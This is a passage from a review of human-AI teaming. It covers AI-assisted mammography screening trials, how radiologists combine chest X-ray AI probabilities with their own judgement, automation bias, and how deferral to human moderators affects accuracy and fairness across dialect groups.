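The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres. Compared with double reading, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives while detecting as many cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%, from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. The specificities in the paper, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a reduction in false positives closer to 20%. The router also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the model was less reliable, although age was not one of its inputs. The study calculated these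 results from past readings, and no clinician worked with CoDoC.

In a second test, Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using images from Dhaka in Bangladesh. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems but did not improve the two strongest. To find out whether a better router could have done more, they let it defer on up to ten separate ranges of scores and even fitted it to the test data, but it still barely improved on the model alone. Any router that uses only the model's confidence score has this limit, because it cannot detect a blind spot that doesn't affect the score.

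Dvijotham and colleagues say that training the model and the router together might work even better. They did not do this because regulation and intellectual property often prevent hospitals from modifying the diagnostic models they use.

### PRAIM: decision referral in German clinics

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied decision referral in practice at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Their study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women, 260,739 of them with AI support. It used a commercial version of Vara's model. Unlike in the simulation, radiologists still read the examinations tagged as normal, and they could reject any alert.

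Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some cases never would. Radiologists detected 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

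PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to open each examination in the viewer with AI, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used that viewer. Before they chose, the worklist showed which examinations the model had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for comparing images. The control group therefore received a larger share of the suspicious examinations.

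To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given who the two readers were and whether the model had tagged it as normal. They weighted each examination by the probability that it would have been in the other group. If a pair of readers used AI for 90% of their normal-tagged examinations, each of those read with AI got a weight of 0.1 and each read without it got 0.9. The comparison thus relies most on situations in which radiologists were about as likely to use AI as not.

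The correction greatly increases the estimated gain, since uncorrected detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of only about 8%. A larger corrected gain makes sense if radiologists were avoiding the AI viewer for suspicious examinations, but the result then depends on having modelled their choices correctly. In a check with a placebo in place of the AI, the same method gave a difference of 0.8%, close to the expected zero. However, the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a sizeable bias.

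The safety net's direct contribution is easier to follow, because the software logged each step.

| Step in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Model rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts, changing a reader's decision in 0.4% of examinations. The 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Only later follow-up of the women whose alerts were rejected can establish how many of those 1,156 alerts were correct.

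Another concern is that the "normal" tags could make radiologists read less carefully. Radiologists using AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations (0.13 per 1,000), while those in the control group found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the model had also rated normal (0.23 per 1,000). Chance or the radiologists' self-selection could also explain the gap. Radiologists using AI spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. They see the tag before they read the examination, and the safety net was designed to avoid giving advice that early.

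### A randomised trial and a paired one

The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, the model routed examinations with a score of 1 to 9 to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. It also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

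Detecting more cancers does not necessarily mean missing fewer harmful ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is within the 20% increase that the trial allowed for AI to count as no worse than double reading. Because the interval includes 1, the result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

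Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if it misses no fewer. Detecting 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would apparently not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may still help, but it will take longer to show whether it does.

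Still, MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a model can replace much of the second reader's work without obvious harm. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, notes that only one randomised trial has shown increased detection, in one country and with one system.

Elías-Cabot and colleagues went further in a trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in *Nature Medicine*. They let the model clear low-risk mammograms with no human reading at all. Each of 31,301 women had her images assessed under both strategies, so differences between groups of women could not affect the result. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main figures:

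| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The workload fell by 63.6%, but recalls increased too much for the AI strategy to count as no worse on that measure. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only with AI and 24 only with double reading. In 11 of those 24, the model had rated the examination low-risk, so no radiologist saw it under the AI strategy. Nine of these 11 were tomosynthesis examinations, which build up a layered image of the breast. The other 13 had gone to two radiologists with AI support, who did not recall the women. Any two rounds of reading would disagree on some examinations, even without a model. The design also cannot compare interval cancers, because a cancer found by either strategy gets treated.

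*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, a model instead identified women at high risk after a clear mammogram. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that those who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". The largest trial so far began in England in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

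### What the models learned from

Developers trained each model in the decision-referral, CoDoC, PRAIM, MASAI and Córdoba studies for its own accuracy. Any complementing came from the routing and radiologists' judgement. PRAIM came closest to an exception, since Vara tuned one model for high sensitivity, to triage normal examinations, and another for high specificity, to run the safety net. This tuning fits each model to its job in the workflow, but not to the kinds of cancer that radiologists miss.

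Screening data can make it harder to train a model to complement human readers. Leibig and colleagues' dataset included only cancers that screening had found. A model trained on such data can learn from cancers that one reader missed, but it has no examples of cancers that both readers missed.

*Performance across different versions* compares two versions of a commercial model on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%. The improvement was therefore in cancers that radiologists were already catching, whereas a complementary model would have to improve on interval cancers. No training could bring that share to 100%, because some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram.

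### What a trial of complementary training would need

A trial would have to compare two models that differ only in their training objective, with the same architecture and training data, and with thresholds tuned separately for each model but with equal care. If researchers compared a new complementary model with an older commercial one, they could not tell whether the objective or the newer technology had caused any difference in results. The trial should also record how each model performs alone, so that researchers can test for complementarity.

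The training data would need each radiologist's first answer, recorded before any discussion, and interval cancers traced back to the mammograms that readers had cleared. Individual radiologists' blind spots would be very hard to learn. PRAIM's 119 radiologists averaged about 7,800 readings each, which would include around 48 cancers. If they missed cancers at the same rate as the radiologists in Leibig and colleagues' data, each would have missed about six, far too few to reveal a pattern. The model would therefore have to learn the errors of radiologists as a group.

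Developers would also have to settle the workflow before training. A complementary model may give up accuracy on obvious cancers because radiologists rarely miss them. That could be acceptable where at least one person reads every mammogram, as in MASAI. In the Córdoba workflow, the same model could clear a mammogram that shows an obvious cancer, and no radiologist would see it. Even with a fixed workflow, radiologists may perform differently when they read only selected cases, and they may follow the new model's advice more or less readily than the old one's.

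Trial size is another obstacle. Joint training gained little on lymph-node slides and often little in later tests, so a trial should be able to detect a small difference. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in cancers found, from 6.4 to 6.7 per 1,000 women, a randomised trial would need about a million women in each arm. A paired design would need far fewer, because only the cancers that one strategy finds and the other misses affect the comparison. In Córdoba, 78 such cancers were enough for a clear result. It would make sense to start with a paired trial and, if that found a worthwhile gain, follow it with a randomised trial large enough to count interval cancers.

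The thresholds would need checking at every site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography model ran at 12 sites in the English health service without affecting care, its scores had shifted enough to require new thresholds. A hospital can adjust the thresholds of a locked model, but retraining the model around radiologists' errors would require the manufacturer's cooperation and probably new regulatory approval.

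## Chest X-rays and mammograms: what radiologists do with advice

Training a model to work with a reviewer depends on predicting how the reviewer will use it. Bansal and colleagues assumed a reviewer who accepts any answer the model is confident enough in, and Mahmood and colleagues assumed one who follows the model only when unsure. Professional radiologists, who fit neither description well, tend to move part of the way towards the model's answer, even when they would have done better to ignore it.

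### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with chest X-rays. (The paper first circulated in 2023, so some reanalyses of its data predate the current version.) They recruited 194 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 more from a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists read X-rays of 324 past Stanford patients. For each possible finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

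The radiologists saw X-rays alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that uses only the image. Most radiologists (159) read X-rays of 15 patients under each of the four conditions and never saw a patient twice. The 33 in Vietnam read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read X-rays of 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how radiologists change their assessment of an X-ray when they see the AI's probabilities.

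Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The main analysis covered airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85 on these findings, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's raised the AUC to 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

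Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by 18%. But it did not bring their answers significantly closer to the specialists' verdict, and it slowed the radiologists down by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the gap between their answers and that verdict by 4%.

Using the same data, Martin (2026) calculated in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that radiologists' accuracy across all 15 findings the AI covers was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. These figures are high partly because many of the findings are rare. On the two main findings, the radiologists' follow-up decisions matched the specialists' verdict only 73% of the time.

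The average effect was small because gains and losses nearly canceled. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a probability close to zero and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they had been unsure on their own, and worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent. So confidence did not stop these radiologists from following advice, contrary to what Mahmood and colleagues assumed.

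### Counting the same shadow twice

Someone who uses information correctly can't expect to do worse for having more of it. The losses therefore suggest that radiologists combined the AI's number with their own opinion in the wrong way. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how, using odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p):

new odds = (own odds)^d × (AI's ratio)^b

The AI's ratio measures how much more often the AI gives that number when the finding is present than when it is absent. Under Bayes' rule, the correct way to update, b and d both equal 1. For the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.

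The radiologists also used the wrong ratio. Because they and the AI look at the same picture, the right ratio compares X-rays about which the radiologist already holds the same opinion. The radiologists instead behaved as if the two opinions were independent, which is the double-counting that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analysed mathematically.

Suppose 20% of patients have an opacity. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, while the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's estimate is above the base rate, so it looks like evidence for an opacity. It raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67.

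But the AI is reacting to the same shadow, and it may usually give a higher number when such a shadow is a real opacity. Suppose that among X-rays this radiologist rates at 30%, the AI gives about 40% to one in ten patients with an opacity and to one in five without. The correct ratio is then 0.5, so the AI's answer is evidence against an opacity. The radiologist's odds are 0.43, so the correct new odds are 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.21, or a probability of 18%. The fitted formula gives odds of 0.43^0.88 × 2.67^0.26 = 0.61, or a probability of 38%.

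The second row of the table repeats the calculation for an AI that is confident there is no opacity, with an assumed correct ratio of 0.1.

| AI's probability | Radiologist alone | Correct belief with AI | Radiologist's belief with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 18% | 38% |
| 2% | 30% | 4% | 20% |

Radiologists adjust their estimate in the right direction but not far enough when the AI is confident, and in the wrong direction when it is unsure. The typical radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above one third. An unsure AI can lead this radiologist to recommend follow-up for a patient they would rightly have left alone without it.

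Giving the AI more weight would make that mistake worse. If b and d were both 1 but the wrong ratio stayed the same, the radiologist would end up at 53%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that ignoring the overlap can make decisions worse than having no AI, while underweighting the AI cannot do so by itself.

Their data fit this account. In 22.5% of readings, the ratio that ignores the overlap pointed in the opposite direction from the correct one, and the AI increased the radiologists' average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, it pointed the right way without overstating the evidence, and error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, it pointed the right way but overstated the evidence, and error rose by 3.2 points. Across all readings, these changes average out to almost zero, consistent with the overall effect. They did not preregister their choice of model, but the alternatives they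 tried could not reproduce the harm from uncertain AI predictions.

### The radiologist or the AI, but rarely both

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the AI, the radiologist, or the radiologist shown the AI's probability should decide each case on airspace opacity. Their rule for assigning cases used only that probability. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed finding.

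Joint reading was seldom the best choice. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists did better with its estimate than without, but the AI alone did better still and took none of their time. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and by a wider margin if they hadn't seen its estimate.

If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient compared with having them read every case. If radiologists updated correctly on the AI's prediction, the AI alone would decide far fewer cases, only 21% at $10,000 per miss.

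In Leibig and colleagues' decision referral, radiologists read the uncertain mammograms without seeing the model's answer. The chest X-ray experiment gives a behavioural reason for this design.

The calculation is incomplete as a plan for a hospital because it treats each finding separately. A radiologist who still has to check the X-ray for a fracture saves little time if the AI decides whether there is an opacity. Like the earlier simulations of routing, the calculation also assumes that radiologists would read a selected set of cases the same way they read any other.

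### Fitting a model to one radiologist

The estimated weights describe a typical radiologist, but individual results varied, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings. If developers knew in advance who would benefit, they could tailor the model to each radiologist, or at least decide for each one whether to show its advice.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for such predictors among 140 of the participants. They measured error as the distance from the specialists' average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all 15 findings, the AI's effect ranged from 1.3 points more error to 1.4 points less, a wide range given unaided errors of about 6 to 14 points.

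Yu and colleagues used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict which half of the radiologists would benefit more. That half gained 0.07 points, and the other half gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated a half that gained 0.47 points from a half that lost 0.36.

Radiologists' unaided skill didn't reliably predict how much they benefited from the AI either. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same patients, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used different patients for the two measurements. Using the same patients can make the relationship look stronger than it is, because a radiologist who happens to misjudge an X-ray without the AI looks weak, and will probably do better on that X-ray the next time with or without help.

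Across all 227 radiologists, Martin found that calibration was a more promising predictor of who gains from the AI. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point of accuracy per standard deviation of calibration. After accounting for calibration, less accurate radiologists also gained more. But the calibration result was not significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, or with a finer measure of calibration, so it would be a weak basis for deciding who gets which model.

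Yu and colleagues recommend instead testing each radiologist with the tool on representative cases. Complementary training would then need data on how each radiologist responds to advice as well as on what they miss, and in mammography the misses are already too few to learn from.

The AI's error was a better predictor of whether its advice helped than anything about the radiologist. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 17 points, although this group had only 371 readings. Complementary training relies on reviewers to reject such mistakes in the cases they judge well, and these radiologists often failed to do so.

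### When the suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right on the first 10 mammograms, to establish trust, and deliberately wrong on 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
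|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion. But the comparison is between different mammograms, not between readings of the same mammograms with and without a suggestion. If the 12 with bad suggestions were harder to rate, the advice didn't cause all of the drop. The system was also fake, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, so the figures can't be applied to a real tool in use.

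In a 2026 pilot study, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammography cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those cases. The study was small. The aided reading always came second, but a practice effect would have raised sensitivity.

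This is a serious problem for complementary training in a tool that marks suspicious areas. The readers found most of these cancers by themselves, so a complementary model could be weak on them. But when the tool did not mark them, the readers' detections fell by nearly half.

The tool's false alarms did not cause the same harm. Readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy women whom the tool had wrongly marked. The tool printed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled a woman.

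The chest X-ray data show the opposite pattern. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' error fell by 2 to 3 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 60 points too low, and rose by 3 to 5 points when the probability was too high by the same amount. The display might explain some of the difference. CheXpert gave a number for every finding, while the mammography tool left a missed cancer unmarked, so nothing prompted a second look. The errors a reviewer can tolerate seem to depend on the task and the display, so developers can't assume that false alarms are safer than misses.

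Experience may also protect against incorrect AI advice more than Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 23% of readings, compared with 63% for the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without the AI. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition.

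### Can training, incentives or a better display help?

One objection is that these habits can change. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions.

The chest X-ray experiment had already included much of this. The radiologists saw the model's predictions as probabilities. They watched a video, read about the model's record, looked at fifty examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. Some could also win a $120 bonus, with better odds the more accurate they were, but the bonus made no significant difference. Only 16% of the radiologists considered the AI inaccurate.

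Rewarding people for accuracy in general gives them no information about when to trust the AI. A more specific reward can help. Holstein and colleagues offered a bonus for correctly solving cases on which the model had low confidence, and it helped.

Telling people how accurate the AI is might correct the underweighting. In a belief-updating experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people gave AI advice more weight when they believed it was more accurate, and less when they were more confident in their own opinion. But that information would not teach them to allow for overlapping evidence, and in the worked example above, giving the AI more weight led to a worse answer.

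*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) is more encouraging. Radiologists supported by a model were more confident when right and less confident when wrong. The number whose confidence matched their accuracy well rose from 2 of 11 to 8. If this holds elsewhere, advice could improve reviewers' judgement of their own accuracy, which they need in order to use the advice.

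People who use one tool for a long time may learn its weak points. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI for chest X-rays for four years. One of them said, "We've learned what it often gets wrong and check those again." Nobody measured whether they catch those errors. In Yu and colleagues' analysis, previous use of AI tools didn't predict who benefited, but those were other tools, and knowing one model's weaknesses may help little with another.

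Developers can also change when the advice appears. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how readers in the MASAI screening trial looked at each mammogram first without the model's marks and then with them. The trial had good results, and this order may have helped, but the trial did not compare it with other orders.

### Is beating both the right test?

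The chest X-ray result is fairly typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. MIT Sloan, the business school where the research was done, reports that combinations worked best on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and on creating content.

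When the AI was more accurate than the human, combinations of the two tended to do worse than the AI alone, as in the four clinical failures that Campagner and colleagues reported. People who are poor at choosing when to override a model lose more accuracy by overriding a strong one than a weak one. But the meta-analysis covers only the combinations that researchers happened to test, so it cannot show how well a model trained to complement its reviewers would work.

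More recent reviews of medical imaging are no more encouraging. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) found no significant improvement from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that junior doctors with AI still performed worse than senior doctors with AI, after adjustment for scan type.

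Ferrario and colleagues argue that requiring a team to beat both the person and the model is too narrow a standard. It is relative, so an unskilled person and a bad model can meet it by being less bad together than either is alone. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of cases. Working with a model that is right on 75%, the radiologist might reach 83% and meet the standard. With a model that is right on 92%, the radiologist might reach 90%, which falls short of the standard even though more patients get the correct diagnosis. A developer who aimed only to meet the standard would therefore have a reason to choose the weaker model.

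The test also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the effort it takes, so a tiny improvement counts as a success even if it doubles the reading time. Because the test covers the whole dataset, a team can pass while doing worse for one group of patients.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a particular way of working is reliable. They also want reports on whether the gain survives model updates, whether the task measures the right thing, and how much monitoring and training the gain requires. These reports would help patients and regulators decide whether to accept a team's answer, since knowing only that the team outperformed its individual members is of little use to them.

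Still, the narrow test matters when the choice is between joint reading and letting either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. If a radiologist with AI is less accurate than the AI alone, the radiologist's involvement needs some other justification, such as legal responsibility or knowledge of the patient that the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues' delegation analysis is closer to what a hospital needs because it counts both the size of the errors and the time spent avoiding them. The result depends on how much weight a missed finding is given, which they left open.

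## Content moderation: deciding which posts people see

Moderators on online platforms see only a small fraction of what people post, whereas in most of the medical workflows above somebody looks at every scan. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023. That is about four million posts a month for each reviewer, so a model has to decide nearly everything alone, and the router picks the few posts that reviewers see.

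Moderation also has no independent test, like a biopsy in medicine, to show whether a decision was right, so the ground truth is usually the verdict of several raters. Those raters may understand the same rule differently, and communities differ in what they tolerate. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a written policy given to a language model can't replace the deliberation and appeals through which a community works out what its rules mean.

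Reviewers' mistakes may depend on a post's dialect, language and cultural context. A moderator who doesn't know a dialect can mistake teasing for abuse, or miss an insult. Models have the same trouble. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) includes a comment in which a Pakistani user complains of being banned for typing a word that many people consider a slur against Pakistanis. The model in the study wrongly flagged the complaint as toxic. Sending the comment to moderators doesn't help if they would make the same mistake.

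### Spending a fixed review budget

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, scored a model and its moderators as one system. The moderators can check only a fixed share of posts, α, and the model decides the rest. If moderators are always right, as the paper assumes, then

team accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency

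where review efficiency is the share of checked posts that the model would have got wrong. Suppose the model is right on 92% of posts and moderators check 5%. If a fifth of the checked posts were mistakes, the team reaches 93%. If three fifths were, it reaches 95% for the same amount of work.

Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which posts human moderators review. A common method sends them the posts with the highest p, the model's estimate of the probability that a post is toxic. The alternative sends the posts the model is least certain about, which are those with the highest p × (1 − p). This value peaks when p is one half. A post that the model rates 98% likely to be toxic therefore ranks near the top under the first method and near the bottom under the second. The model is probably right about such posts, so reviewing them would rarely change the decision.

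They trained several versions of BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from about 50 news sites. Choosing posts the model was uncertain about raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It raised the team's AUC by only about 0.01, but on the Wikipedia comments this was a larger gain than any change of model achieved.

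The toxicity ranking gave higher team accuracy only when moderators could check more than about 10% of the Wikipedia comments. The models made more false alarms than misses, so moderators who work far enough down the list of flagged comments will correct many errors. But they will mostly be clearing harmless comments, while the abuse that the models missed stays up.

Accuracy was also a poor measure of how well the models performed on new material. The basic model's accuracy rose from 92% on Wikipedia comments to 96% on news comments, while its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.78. Only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, so, as in cancer screening, a model could be highly accurate while missing most of what it was meant to find.

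Because the simulated moderator never errs, the uncertainty rule accounts only for the model's weaknesses. It is a reject option with a quota, and it would send moderators an uncertain post even if none of them could read the language. The rule also depends on the model's uncertainty being high when it is wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a model may be wrong with high confidence about reclaimed slurs or posts that argue against abuse. The rule would be unlikely to send those posts to moderators.

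### Confident mistakes and the groups they fall on

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. Its five datasets include the news comments, grouped by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity.

As the threshold rose, average accuracy on the cases the model still answered improved in all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group often improved less or fell. In a dataset of celebrity photos, this group's accuracy fell. In three others, including the news comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In the fifth, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, this group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% once the model answered only half of the cases, while the next-worst group's rose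 from 77% to 95%.

For example, suppose a model judges 1,000 harmless posts in a majority dialect and 100 in a minority dialect, and moderators get the posts it judges with low confidence. In the majority dialect, the model is right on 900 posts, 800 of them with high confidence, and wrong on 100, 30 of them with high confidence. In the minority dialect, it has learned to treat certain harmless words as abuse. It is right on 40 posts, 20 of them with high confidence, and wrong on 60, 45 of them with high confidence.

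| Who decides | Right, majority dialect | Right, minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Model, all posts | 90% | 40% |
| Model, only the posts it keeps | 96% | 31% |
| Team, if moderators are always right | 97% | 55% |
| Team, if moderators are right on 95% of majority and 60% of minority posts | 96% | 41% |

Jones and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, shown in the second row. Users experience the team's final decisions, where the gap between the dialects also depends on the moderators. With perfect moderators, the gap shrinks from 50 points to 42. With moderators who are weak in the minority dialect, it grows to 55, even though both groups are slightly better off than with the model alone.

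Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap for a whole team, using 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A separate language model estimated which tweets were in African-American English. They simulated a reviewer with a 75% chance of labelling those tweets correctly and a 90% chance on the rest and, for comparison, a reviewer with a 90% chance on both. In the table, the gap is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless tweets that get flagged) for tweets in African-American English minus the rate for other tweets.

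| Who decides | Accuracy | Gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 88.3% | 23 points |
| Biased annotator alone | 84.3% | 7 points |
| Team with biased annotator, joint training | 92.9% | 37 points |
| Team with biased annotator, comparing confidences | 92.4% | 41 points |
| Even-handed annotator alone | 89.8% | 3 points |
| Team with even-handed annotator, joint training | 93.4% | 29 points |
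| Team with even-handed annotator, comparing confidences | 93.2% | 45 points |

Deferral made the team more accurate but less fair than either member. The annotator's bias can't fully explain this, because the gap also grew with the even-handed annotator. The router seems not to have sent many of the classifier's false alarms on African-American English to a person for correction. This could happen if the classifier is confidently wrong about the dialect, although Mozannar and Sontag don't test this explanation. When they made the annotator worse on the other tweets instead, joint training left the gap at 23 points, while comparing confidences reduced it to 15.

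These gaps come from five random splits of the data and are uncertain by several points. The labels treated as correct are human judgements, so some of them are wrong if the original annotators misread the dialect. The biased annotator is invented, and none of the moderation studies discussed here measured how often real moderators misjudge posts in particular dialects.

One way to keep the accuracy gap between groups from widening as a model becomes more selective is to reduce the model's own disparities first. Jones and colleagues used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which trains a model to do better on its worst group rather than on average. The resulting models were about equally accurate across groups when they answered every case, and making them more selective then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, so a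 platform would have to label posts by dialect or religion.

Group DRO also conflicts with complementary training, which would let a model do badly on a dialect that the moderators read well. That may be acceptable if the moderators do see those posts. It makes more sense to require equal error rates across groups for the team's final decisions than for the model. Mozannar and Sontag suggest that training the classifier and router jointly should make this requirement easier to impose, because the classifier can adapt along with the router, but they did not try it.

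### Rules that moderators write themselves

A person who knows a community may be able to identify where a model goes wrong even when the model's confidence is no guide. Lai and colleagues tested this with a method they call conditional delegation. Before the model goes into use, people write keyword rules for when to trust it. The platform then acts on a comment only if it contains one of the keywords and the model classifies it as toxic.

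Volunteer moderators on Reddit already write simpler rules for a tool called AutoModerator, which can report every comment containing a given word. Adding the model allows rules that would be useless alone, such as reporting comments that contain "you". That keyword worked well on Wikipedia because the model could distinguish personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

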